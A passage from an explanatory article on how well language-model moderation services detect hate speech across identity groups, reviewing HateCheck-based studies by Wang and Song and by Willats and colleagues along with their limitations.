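Wang and Song next compared the models' stated reasons. When Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", the reason it gave was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of one individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Wang and Song then searched the reasons for phrases of each kind. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught others. In 22 of those, its reason for the miss treated the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, while its reason for at least one other version cited a protected group. The same contrast appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

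Some of these verdicts are more defensible than Wang and Song allow. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat to murder "that woman" is weaker evidence of hatred towards women than the matching threat is of hatred towards trans people. HateCheck gives both sentences the same label, but they may be an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that swapping the identity term should change the verdict. Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening" can't be defended this way, because that sentence attacks women in general.

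The stated reasons may also not be the real ones, since language models can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached a verdict. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* adds that human moderators are more likely to accept an incorrect explanation when it is fluent. The inconsistency in the reasons matters because they show how a model would justify its verdict to a moderator, but they do not prove that the model reacted to a difference between personal and group hatred.

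Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained, at 6.7 points for Hy4, 2.6 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for GLM. DeepSeek's gap fell by 1.8 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 4.1 to a rise of 0.5, so the definition may have helped a little, and a substantial improvement is still possible.

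The definition did change Hy4's treatment of immigrants. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 cases that Hy4 had previously caught, its stated reason for the miss was that the definition did not list immigrants. HateCheck counts these as errors, although they follow from a literal reading of the definition. Hy4 evidently used the definition, which had already settled whether women are protected, so its errors on women probably come from how it judges whether a sentence attacks a group.

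### Fewer false alarms

The old form of the bias was much weaker in these four models. GLM flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on the shared templates its excess for black people fell to 3.6 percentage points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8).

Reclaimed slurs account for much of the difference. They caused 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about black people, and HateCheck includes sentences with reclaimed slurs for only some groups. They cannot explain the remaining 3.6 points, because the shared templates contain no reclaimed slurs. But with 96 harmless templates, 3.6 points is only three or four sentences.

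False alarms on reclaimed slurs still harm the people who use those words, even if these errors aren't evidence that a filter reacts to the group's ordinary name. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture how attitudes towards reclaimed language vary within a community. A policy that treats every use by a group member as harmless would also miss this variation.

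The models also did far better than earlier classifiers on sentences that quote hate to condemn it. MiniMax, which Wang and Song single out for its errors on this test, got 84% right, compared with 16% for Perspective about six years earlier. MiniMax's mistakes were spread evenly across groups, so the quoted words seem to have caused them.

All four models made the same mistake in 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. Most of these mistakes came from a disagreement about definitions. In 24 of the cases, the models flagged abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck does not count as hate speech.

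### Do these results apply to the strongest models?

The four models were inexpensive services from Chinese developers, chosen as suitable for labelling large amounts of text. They are reasonable stand-ins for what a cost-conscious platform might use, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models, especially because the four models' results varied widely. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on its sentences, which would make their accuracy look better than it is.

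*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) tested leading proprietary models by swapping the identities of a joke's speaker and listener while keeping the joke the same. The swaps changed how often the models refused to produce a joke, what intention they attributed to the speaker and how much harm they predicted. These were not moderation tasks, and some of the differences may be reasonable because a joke's meaning can depend on who tells it. But the results show that leading models still react to identity when the wording stays fixed. Törnberg's test, which included GPT-5, found a similar sensitivity to dialect.

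### Adding a group by editing the policy

Fixes based on a list of group names had little effect on names outside the list. If the model reads a policy, a developer can work around this by naming a missing group in the policy.

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, tested this with their Contextual Policy Engine. The system stores a hate speech policy, retrieves the passages most relevant to a post, and has a language model decide whether the post breaks them. Without retraining anything, the researchers added three groups to HateCheck's templates and to the policy's list of protected identities. The groups were Trump voters, homeless people and furries (people who identify with human-like animal characters).

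The table gives F1, with the other systems set to detect only hate speech.

| System | HateCheck's seven groups | Three added groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Policy Engine | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| OpenAI | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective | 0.851 | 0.143 |

The policy engine applied its rules to the new groups almost as accurately as to the old ones. But the new sentences used the same templates, so they contained no new forms of abuse.

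The comparison favours the policy engine, because only that system was given a policy that protected the new groups. Willats and colleagues work for the company that built it. Perspective and Llama Guard may have correctly followed rules that do not protect Trump voters. Willats and colleagues say that users of the other systems cannot extend protection without retraining, but Inan and colleagues designed the original Llama Guard to accept a new policy in its prompt. It would have been fairer to give Llama Guard the same policy.

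OpenAI's scores also call for caution. Its service missed none of HateCheck's 2,563 hateful sentences, but OpenAI had used HateCheck examples in training an earlier version. And because 77% of the sentences about the added groups were hateful, a filter that flagged every sentence about those groups would have an F1 of 0.87, not far below OpenAI's 0.923.

Naming a group in the policy protected it, but the policy engine's error rates still differed between groups. The engine wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless sentences about Trump voters, 9% of those about furries and 3% of those about homeless people, although all three groups appeared in the same templates. It also missed 6% of the hateful sentences about Trump voters and roughly 1% of those about each of the other groups.

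In a final experiment, the researchers removed one of the three groups from the policy at a time. The system then correctly allowed 97% to 99% of sentences about the removed group, including attacks. But after they removed furries, the system also caught fewer of the hateful sentences about Trump voters (86%, down from 94%) and flagged more of the harmless ones (25%, up from 15%), even though the policy's protection of Trump voters had not changed. A platform that edits the rules for one group therefore needs to retest the system on the others.
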